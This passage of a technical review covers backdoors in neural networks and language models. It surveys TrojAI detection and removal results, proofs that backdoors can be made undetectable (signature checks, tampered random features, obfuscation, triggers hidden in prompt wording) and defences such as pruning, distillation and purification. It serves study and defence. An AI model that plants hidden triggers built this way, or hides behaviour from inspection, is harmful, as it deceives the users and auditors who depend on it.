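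The judgement is based partly on attacks that the rounds did not measure. Reese and colleagues point to triggers based on abstract ideas or on the course of a conversation, which contain no particular word to search for. The triggers in TrojAI's text and language-model rounds were inserted words, phrases or characters. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute showed that more abstract triggers are technically possible by building backdoors that respond to a topic such as computer science, but the leaderboard has no score for detecting them.

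Reese and colleagues' claim that trigger inversion was "arguably" the programme's most successful approach is also a judgement. Teams often changed or mixed their methods between submissions, so the leaderboard compares teams more directly than it compares approaches.

The programme's design left other gaps. The evaluators made all their backdoored language models by fine-tuning existing ones, because training from scratch would have cost too much. They therefore did not test detectors on language models that had been backdoored through poisoned pretraining data and then put through all the later stages of training. Finding poisoned examples in a dataset was largely outside the programme's scope. The detectors also scanned each model as the evaluators delivered it, so the scores do not indicate how often a scan would succeed after a user had fine-tuned the model for a new task.

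## What has been proved about detection

TrojAI tested particular detectors on particular models, so its results do not show whether a better detector could catch every backdoor. Several groups have proved that no detector can always work, but each proof depends on assumptions about what the attacker controls, what the detector is given and, in most cases, which mathematical problems computers cannot solve quickly.

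### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave "undetectable" a definition from cryptography. Before then, researchers had often used the word for backdoors that had merely got past the detectors of the day. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

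The definition compares the models that an honest training program produces with those that the attacker's program produces. Both programs use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. Let $h$ be a random honest model, $\tilde h$ a random backdoored one, and $A$ a detector that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The detector's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|.$$

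A detector that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.02, the difference between the two rates. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, where $n$ is a security setting comparable to the length of a password. An advantage is negligible if, for every $k$, it eventually falls below $1/n^k$ as $n$ grows. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not.

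A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient detector that can only submit inputs and read the outputs can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones with a ROC-AUC noticeably above 0.5. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for efficient detectors that receive the full description of the model, including every weight.

The bank's own accuracy test counts as a detector, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. The same reasoning applies to tests of resistance to adversarial examples. Suppose a training method guaranteed classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a classifier that misclassifies a slightly altered version of every input, and no efficient test could tell it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore see undetectable backdoors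 as a serious obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

### Triggers that carry a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor trigger. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and randomly chooses "even" or "odd" for each group. The backdoor activates only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the attacker's choice. A given input activates it by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, about one in a million when $n$ is 20. The attacker can make any input activate it by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

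This lock is weak because the network stores the attacker's choices, so anyone who can read them can open it. A digital signature avoids this problem. A private signing key produces a short code, the signature, for any message, and a public verification key checks it. Someone who has only the public key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. Signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

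The attacker treats each input as having three parts: $w$, the bulk of the content; $y$, a single bit for the answer the attacker wants; and $\sigma$, a set of bits that hardly affect the content, such as the last digits of the amounts in a loan application. If $h$ is the original classifier and $vk$ the verification key, the backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \text{ under } vk,\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

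To set off the backdoor, the attacker signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. The trigger is therefore different for every input.

The two classifiers can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A detector that works by submitting inputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. All its queries will get the answers that the original classifier would give, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. The construction works for any classifier.

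The proof also rules out some detection methods that use the weights. For example, trigger inversion would require forging a signature, even if the person attempting it had found the verification key in the network. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help either, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

However, the proof does not rule out a detector that finds the signature check itself. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, and they acknowledge that someone who inspects the network may find it. They show that a network can check certain signatures in four layers, so the check could run alongside a deep classifier without making it deeper. They expect such a network to look fairly natural but could not prove that it would. The check also adds units to the network, so a customer who had specified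 the design, like the customer in *BadNets*, could discover it by counting them.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

For a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right).$$

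The trainer picks the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so only the output weights $w_i$ are learned from data. An honest trainer draws every entry of $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution.

The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ as the backdoor key and draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, under which $g_i\cdot k$ is always very close to a half-integer such as 1.5 or −2.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by a half cycle, plus some number of whole cycles, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum therefore also changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer.

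Suppose two features have output weights 0.6 and 0.8, and that for some input $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ equals 0.1 and 0.3. The cosines are 0.809 and −0.309, and the weighted sum is $0.485-0.247=0.238$, so the classifier outputs +1. If adding $k$ changes these two values by 1.5 and −2.5, the cosines become −0.809 and 0.309, so the sum becomes −0.238 and the classifier outputs −1.

The attacker uses the agreed data, network design and training algorithm. An auditor who checked all of these would find nothing wrong unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

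The attacker's vectors lie close to a stack of evenly spaced parallel sheets, a pattern called "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows the direction of $k$ can see the gaps between the sheets. To anyone else, the vectors should look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution. This claim depends on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the problem of distinguishing random data from data with this kind of hidden periodic pattern. Bruna, Regev and others had shown that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems involve finding the shortest steps between grid points or estimating their length. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies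 on similar assumptions.

The proof shows that any successful detector could be used to solve the hard problem. Given vectors of unknown origin, one could build a network from them and run the detector on it. The result would show whether the vectors came from the normal distribution or the pancakes. If no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart, no efficient detector exists, whatever statistics it computes from the weights and even if it also has the training data.

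The proof requires the classifier to give every input a clear margin, so that every sum is far enough from zero to flip reliably. The key can be fairly small. In a network with 10,000 inputs, one version changes 100 of them and has length 20, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues estimate that natural adversarial examples need a change of length about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. Unlike the backdoor based on signatures, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain $k$, then use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random features, under a different hardness assumption.

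### What happens to these backdoors in fine-tuning

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent to gradient descent if the gradient of the loss is zero for all its weights, so that fine-tuning never changes them. They prove that an attacker can convert any network into a persistent one that gives the same outputs. The conversion places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can alter the answer of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change in any single weight therefore leaves the output the same, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

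This result is of limited use to an attacker. The proof applies to perceptrons, units that output only 0 or 1. Their output is constant except at the threshold, so gradient descent is of little use for training them. In an ordinary network with graded outputs, a small change in one copy would usually affect the result. A user would also notice that hours of fine-tuning had not lowered the loss.

The signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning in a more realistic way. The user's data contains no valid signatures, so the verification part stays off throughout. If that part ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, the gradients inside it are zero, as in the dormant yellow-sticker detector in the toy model. The rest of the network can still learn the new task normally. Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that most natural versions of the construction would behave this way.

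They leave open whether the random-feature backdoor can survive gradient descent. If the user freezes the $g_i$ and retrains only the output weights, the algebra suggests that it will, because adding $k$ reverses every cosine whatever the output weights are. It would be fragile if the user trained the whole network. With a key of length 20, moving one $g_i$ by 0.0125 in the direction of $k$ changes $g_i\cdot k$ by 0.25, so the key shifts that cosine by three-quarters of a cycle instead of half a cycle and no longer reliably reverses it.

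### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond random Fourier features and proves a white-box result for neural networks trained by any method. The result depends on the assumption that honest training includes scrambling the finished network before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The backdoored network then has to resemble other scrambled networks, not ordinary ones.

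The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The conversions round some numbers, so the new network's outputs match the original's only approximately.

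The attacker adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The guarantee alone doesn't cover this change, because a backdoored circuit behaves differently from the original on triggered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

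Suppose the backdoor opens only when the input contains a 128-bit seed that generates a particular 256-bit string stored in the circuit. If the stored string is truly random, there is almost certainly no such seed, because there are only $2^{128}$ seeds for $2^{256}$ possible strings. Without a seed the backdoor can never open, so the circuit always behaves like the original, and iO makes the obfuscated versions of the two indistinguishable once the circuits are padded to the same size. If the attacker instead stores a string generated from a secret seed, the backdoor works for the attacker, but nobody else can efficiently tell that the string isn't random. The obfuscated network with a working backdoor is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscated original.

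Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature in the input, so that people who see triggered inputs cannot make their own. For language models, they hide the trigger in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. This further assumes that the attacker has a suitable method of steganography, the concealment of one message inside another.

Cryptographers have built iO from well-studied assumptions, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether practical, less rigorous kinds of obfuscation would work. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier remarked that iO is too weak to provide white-box undetectability. Their remark is compatible with the later constructions because they were comparing backdoored networks with the output of natural training, which includes no obfuscation. An obfuscated network would stand out in a public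 collection of ordinary ones. Most people download a pretrained model to fine-tune it, and an obfuscated one would presumably be a poor starting point.

### A limit that more computing power would not remove

The cryptographic results assume that the detector has limited time. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and examines whether one detector could work against every attacker who poisons training data.

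In this set-up, a coin toss decides whether a model's $N$ training examples all come from a clean distribution $P_0$ or whether a share $\gamma$ of them come from an attacker's distribution $P_b$. The detector must determine which case holds, and guessing gives an error rate $\alpha$ of 0.5. A universal detector must keep its error rate below a set level for every pair $P_0$ and $P_b$ whose probabilities for some event differ by at least $1-\beta$. The detector receives the whole training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$. If it fails with this information, a detector that has only the trained model must fail too.

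A small example shows the difficulty. Let the possible training examples be the numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks ten of them at random and draws every training example from those ten. The detector sees two training examples. If they are different, they tell it nothing, because the attacker could have picked any ten numbers. The only clue is a repeat, which has a probability of 1 in 10 under attack and 1 in 100 otherwise. A detector that raises the alarm whenever it sees a repeat misses 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean datasets. Its error rate is

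$$\tfrac12(0.90+0.01)=0.455,$$

and no other detector can do better.

More data would solve the problem here. Twenty examples under attack can include at most ten different numbers, while twenty clean ones include about 18 on average. But if there are a trillion possible examples and the attacker's list has 100 billion, repeats remain rare until the dataset contains hundreds of thousands of examples. In general, if $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible examples, Pichler and colleagues prove that a universal detector needs

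$$N\ge\frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

When $|\mathcal X|$ is large, $N$ has to grow roughly with its square root. When $|\mathcal X|$ is infinite, no finite dataset is enough, and a universal detector can guarantee nothing better than guessing. Pichler and colleagues worked out the minimum for several well-known datasets, with an error rate of 10% and $\beta=0.001$:

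| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10^{6.35}$ | $10$ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | $10^{13.51}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | $256^{3072}$ | $10^{3697}$ |

The figures for pictures are less alarming than they look, because they count every possible arrangement of pixels and the clean distribution in the proof makes all arrangements equally likely. Nearly every "clean" picture is therefore noise, which a detector for handwritten digits doesn't have to handle. Also, as in the example with numbers, the attacker's examples are ordinary clean ones drawn from a secret list, and the definition does not require the trained model to misbehave. A detector therefore counts as failing even if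 the change it misses does no harm.

Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack changes the classifier. The classifier separates two clouds of points, and the detector measures the training points along one fixed direction and checks whether the spread of values looks normal. An attacker who knows the direction moves some of the points and switches their labels in a way that leaves those measurements statistically unchanged. With about half of 150 training points poisoned, the classifier's dividing line moved, but the detector did not flag the data. A detector that used another direction might have caught the attack. This example better supports their practical conclusion that every detector relies on assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that an attacker who learns those assumptions can exploit them. They do not claim that detection fails in every setting.

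They also prove that detection is possible when there are few possible examples. A detector can compare how often each one occurs with how often it should. Solved for the number of training examples, their result guarantees an error rate of at most $\alpha$ once

$$N>\frac{|\mathcal X|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X|}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the attacker poisons 10% of the data, using examples that never occur in clean data ($\beta=0$). With ten possible examples, about 30,000 training examples guarantee an error rate below 5%. With 100 possible examples, the formula gives more than four million. The detector also needs the training data and the exact clean distribution, neither of which comes with a downloaded model.

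### Where defence is possible

Since a detector that examines only the model can fail, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender something more to work with. The defender receives a model together with one particular input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They describe this as a game over a class of functions $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

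1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an honest function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must say which.

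If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing the trigger $x^*$, then for some classes of functions the defender could only guess. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could let $f$ output 1 on $x^*$ and let $f^*$ output 1 on a different input chosen at random. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input.

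With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

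The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, uses them to predict the answer on the given input, and compares this prediction with the model's actual answer. A rare backdoor will seldom affect the random inputs, so the prediction usually matches the honest function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one, and the proof guarantees the defender at least a 99.8% chance of winning after enough votes. If the VC dimension were a million, the same calculation would give no guarantee.

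This method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also show that defence can be easier than learning, using decision trees that sort inputs of random bits through a series of yes-or-no questions. A leaf 30 questions deep receives one input in $2^{30}$, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million gets that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long list of conditions, which tends to put its trigger in a deep leaf. The defender can therefore check an input by running the tree on it once and seeing how deep it goes.

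For general circuits of logic gates, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient defender can recognise noticeably better than by guessing, even given the whole circuit and the triggering input. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. Its honest function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses. The attacker flips the output on one input, and the defender cannot tell because they cannot predict what the output should have been. A useful classifier's outputs are much more predictable. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether the impossibility extends to circuits with few layers.

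The positive results of Christiano and colleagues also require the trigger to be drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, a condition that real attackers need not meet. The attacker in *BadNets* chose a yellow square that ordinary road signs don't have. Relearning the function from pictures of ordinary signs guarantees nothing about pictures with the square. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model for AI systems that behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and they note that the random trigger weakens that comparison too.

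### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This holds for detectors that can only query the model. For detectors that have the weights, they proved it for two kinds of shallow network with random features, and Kalavasis and colleagues proved it for obfuscated networks. Neither group proved it for the image classifiers and language models that people usually download.

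The proofs also do not show that ordinary backdoors are well hidden. TrojAI's detectors found many of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can often expose it. Their constructions require an attacker who controls the training program or the finished network, so someone who can only edit web pages that end up in a training set could not use them.

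The guarantees also describe what happens as $n$ grows, whereas a real network has a fixed size. In the random-feature network with 10,000 inputs, the security of a key that changes only 100 of them depends on the hardness of a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions, not 10,000. The theorem does not give an estimate of how long an inspector would need to solve a problem of that size. An attacker could make the problem harder by using a key that changes more inputs, but the changes would then be easier to notice.

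These objections weaken the claim that hidden backdoors of this kind are common or easy to build, but they lend less support to the idea that a scanner could certify any model as clean. A supplier who wants to deceive a customer will choose a better-hidden backdoor over a typical one if it is available, and Goldwasser and colleagues think the signature construction is simple enough to be practical. A customer who inspects the weights might find the backdoor, but would first have to recognise a signature check among millions of other operations. If the customer can only query the model, the attacker doesn't need to hide the check at all. Anyone who claims that a scanner finds every backdoor would have to explain why these constructions are outside its scope, or show that the cryptographic assumptions are false.

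All the impossibility results assume limits on what the defender knows or is trying to do. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender could easily detect their circuit backdoor with the secret key the attacker used to build it. More generally, they suggest that access to the whole training process might make detection feasible even when a backdoor cannot be detected from the finished model alone. The theorems also do not rule out making a backdoor harmless without first establishing that it exists.

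## Removing a backdoor without finding it first

A detector has to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which the proofs about undetectable backdoors show can be infeasible. Removal avoids this problem because a user can give every model the same treatment. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands without checking for germs. Removal also leaves the user with a model to deploy, which detection alone does not, as *Plato's Form* (2026) points out.

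Treating a model without first finding a backdoor can work if the backdoor is more fragile than the model's ordinary skills, or if the user has clean data with which to rebuild those skills. But treatment usually makes a clean model somewhat worse. If only one of 1,000 models has a backdoor, treating them all will usually degrade the other 999 with no benefit.

### Treating the weights

Pruning deletes the neurons that clean inputs activate least. In the toy model with the yellow sticker, the backdoor's hidden unit outputs zero on every clean picture, so it would be among the first deleted. *Fine-Pruning* adds a round of fine-tuning afterwards, in case the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs also activate.

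Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the suspect one, the teacher. The student sees clean inputs $x$ and minimises

$$\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big),$$

which measures how far its output probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's, $p_T$. If no input contains the trigger, the teacher never demonstrates the backdoor, and a student that starts from random weights has nothing to inherit. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI's programme manager, Kristopher Reese, calls distilling a large model into a smaller one a "pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. It is also expensive, since the student has to learn the whole task. If the trigger does turn up among the inputs, the teacher will pass the backdoor on.

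Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) needs less training because the student starts from the backdoored weights and uses only about 5% of the clean training data. The teacher can be a fine-tuned copy of the same backdoored model, according to *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024). Both networks may then keep any part of the backdoor that fine-tuning failed to remove. NAD left the success rate of the BadBone attack at 99%.

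A TrojAI team at Indiana University developed Selective Amnesia (SEAM), which first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels. This destroys the model's ability to do the ordinary task and, the designers hope, the backdoor as well. The defender then restores the ordinary task by training on a small set of correctly labelled inputs. Random labels move the weights much further than plain fine-tuning does, because they make nearly every answer wrong, while the model already gets most correctly labelled inputs right.

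The toy backdoor would survive even this, because clean pictures change only $w$, whatever their labels. SEAM must therefore rely on real backdoors sharing some features with the ordinary task. The team reports that SEAM outperformed earlier defences on image and text tasks.

ETF-FT, from UC San Diego, uses a regularity called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class tend to gather around a single point, and these points spread out evenly. The San Diego team found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. Their method overwrites the last layer with a randomly oriented, perfectly even arrangement (a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF), freezes it, and fine-tunes everything else on a little clean data. With $K$ classes, the arrangement consists of $K$ vectors of equal length that satisfy

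$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = -\frac{1}{K-1}\quad\text{for } i\neq j.$$

For three classes, the vectors lie 120 degrees apart. The network's old features no longer match the new directions, so the loss starts high and the earlier layers have to change. A backdoor that pushed features towards the old target direction now pushes them in an arbitrary direction. A latent backdoor might be harder to remove, because it makes triggered pictures resemble the target class in the earlier layers. If those layers continue to produce similar features for triggered pictures and pictures of the target class as they adjust, the trigger will still work.

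### Treating the inputs

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and alter each input before it reaches the model, which is called input purification. A TrojAI team at Boston University blurred pictures or filtered out their finest detail, reasoning that triggers tend to be sharp, small-scale patterns. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. A single white pixel on a black background fades to a ninth of its brightness, but the middle of a large white sticker stays white. Blurring would therefore do little against a Post-it note used as a trigger, and it also removes detail that the model needs for ordinary pictures.

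Some triggers add no suspicious text for a defence to filter out. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, and Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that three representative defences either failed against it or caught it by accident. ProAttack's trigger is a naturally worded prompt. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) reports that none of four defences eliminated it on every dataset. The four included ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, and back-translation, which rewords a text by translating it into another language and back.

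Sample rejection means refusing to answer suspicious inputs. It is a form of detection, but the defender judges one input at a time and doesn't have to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The Boston team used a test that switches off random neurons in five runs and compares the model's average confidence with its normal confidence. The test assumes that a trigger makes the answer unusually stable. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on one picture and from 0.99 to 0.98 on another, a threshold of 0.05 rejects the second because its confidence fell by less than that. Peraton's methods, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, alter clean inputs in many ways to measure the model's normal range of responses, then reject inputs whose responses fall outside it. They work better when the defender correctly guesses the kind of trigger.

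### How TrojAI scored removal

A defence could reach an attack success rate of zero by destroying the model, so TrojAI's evaluators combined removal and accuracy in one score, fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a treatment lowers the attack success rate from 0.98 to 0.10 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85, fidelity is $0.898\times 0.944\approx 0.85$. For a clean model, the evaluators set the first factor to 1, so fidelity depends only on lost accuracy.

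Leaving a model unchanged scores 0 if the model is backdoored and 1 if it is clean, which averages 0.5 over a collection where half the models are clean. That average is a useful baseline for the results SRI reported from the June 2024 image round, for which NIST had released 288 training models.

| Method | ASR left in backdoored models (%) | Accuracy, backdoored models (%) | Accuracy, clean models (%) | Fidelity |
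|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 |

Pruning removed most of the backdoors' effect but scored barely higher than doing nothing, because the clean models were right only about half the time after pruning. SRI also reports 0.97 for the last method, but 0.94 fits the other columns if half the models were clean and nearly all triggers worked beforehand.

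PSMA is a second network that compares a new input's activations with those of up to 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or replaces its activations with corrected ones. SRI trained it on 288 sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors triggered by patches, using examples of the triggers. Its high score therefore applies to the kind of attack it was trained on. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the remaining attack success rate from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy from about 97% to 90%.

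The language-model round was harder to prepare for. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, teams received one clean model and one backdoored model as examples, and their programs had an hour of computing time for each of 21 hidden models. The hidden models were versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The planted backdoors worked on roughly 50%, 80% or 95% of triggered prompts. The programs could not see the test prompts while treating the models.

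For language models, fidelity is calculated from the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, instead of from accuracy. Guessing scores 25%, so a treatment that stopped the backdoor completely but lowered a model's score from 60% to 25% would still have a fidelity of 0.42, even though the model would be useless. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the model can still hold a conversation or write code.

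SRI built Tele-LoRA to remove backdoors without finding them first. It trains a small network of 30,000 parameters on known backdoored models. The network takes a new model's activations on harmless sentences as input and predicts a LoRA correction that should suppress the backdoor. This avoids fine-tuning each suspect model, but the network must have been trained on similar attacks.

### A proof that removal can work

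All of these methods depend on assumptions about how backdoors behave. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead make assumptions about the task, and prove that under those assumptions even undetectable backdoors can be removed.

The defender first specifies a "canonical" distribution of clean models, independent of the suspect model, such as the models that honest training would produce. A secure mitigator must turn any sufficiently accurate suspect model into one that is essentially the same as a random draw from this distribution. Anything the attacker hid in the suspect model then has no meaningful effect on the result.

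The guarantee requires that the suspect model be accurate on average and that the correct answers follow one of a few simple patterns. The user can check the first condition with random labelled examples, but generally has to assume the second. Unlike in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker can choose any input in the domain as the trigger, but cannot choose the data.

One theorem covers functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

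$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

Suppose a supplier's model takes 50 inputs and should output this majority, but a backdoor makes it wrong on 1% of input combinations. Those errors can change the weight of any product by at most 0.02, so the four large weights remain close to a half and no other weight exceeds 0.02. The defender queries the model, uses a standard algorithm to list the products with large weights, and then re-estimates those weights from trusted labelled data. The defender takes only the list from the supplier's model, and the backdoor could not alter that list. The theorem applies to any function that is close to a function whose non-zero weights are all large enough. Functions with large enough weights include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

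Another theorem covers tasks whose answers are close to a linear function of numerical inputs. Here the defender corrects one answer at a time. For a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, runs the model on those points, and extrapolates to $x^*$ without ever running the model on $x^*$ itself. Suppose the points are 0.8 and 0.9 away and the model outputs 6.0 and 6.5. The answer changes by 5 per unit of distance, so at $x^*$ it should be $6.0-0.8\times5=2$, even if the backdoored model would output 100 there. The defender repeats this and takes the median, in case some of the random points are also corrupted.

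Each sampled point must be uniformly distributed over the whole domain, because the model is known to be accurate only on average. In many dimensions, nearly all such points lie far from $x^*$, so extrapolation magnifies small errors. With $n$ inputs, the theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is within $\delta/(20n)$ on most points. For 100 inputs and an error of at most 1, the model would have to be accurate to 0.0005 on most points. The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the permitted error. A second version of the method prevents the attacker from biasing the answer in either direction on average, provided that the noise in the true labels is not malicious. A third version extends to polynomials, but errors grow much more.

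The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes does not grow with the number of inputs. Learning a linear function from scratch would take a number of labelled examples at least proportional to $n$. This efficiency is essential because a defender who can train a new model doesn't need to repair a suspect one.

Randomized smoothing, a better-known technique with mathematical guarantees, offers less protection here. It averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input, which works against adversarial examples if most of those answers are right. But an attacker who controls the model can make it wrong on all inputs near a chosen one. TrojAI's teams describe a version that adds noise during training as a certified defence against backdoors, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite work showing that poisoned data can defeat smoothing even when whoever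 trains the model is honest.

Nobody has shown that photographs or language fit the patterns these theorems require. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no secure method can work for every distribution of data, so some restriction on the data is unavoidable. They call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real systems.

### Removal in language models

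*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, describes three new ways to remove backdoors from language models. Antipov reports that attack success rates fell from nearly 100% to 10% or less in some tests.

The third method is the most relevant to someone who downloads a model, because it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first investigated where a backdoor is stored. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. When Li and Kim undid the attacker's changes to the attention modules, the backdoor still worked. Undoing the changes to the MLPs stopped it, but only when they did this in at least 12 consecutive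 blocks. The backdoor was stored redundantly, which helps explain why deleting a few suspicious neurons is seldom enough.

Their defence copies the idea of a vaccine. The defender makes six pairs of fine-tuned copies of the suspect model. Both copies in a pair learn from the same clean data, but one also learns a new backdoor that the defender has invented. Subtracting the weights of one from the other gives a change $\Delta_i$ that is mostly due to the new backdoor. Each channel $j$ (a group of weights belonging to one neuron) then receives the score

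$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_i\|\Delta_{i,j}\|+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}.$$

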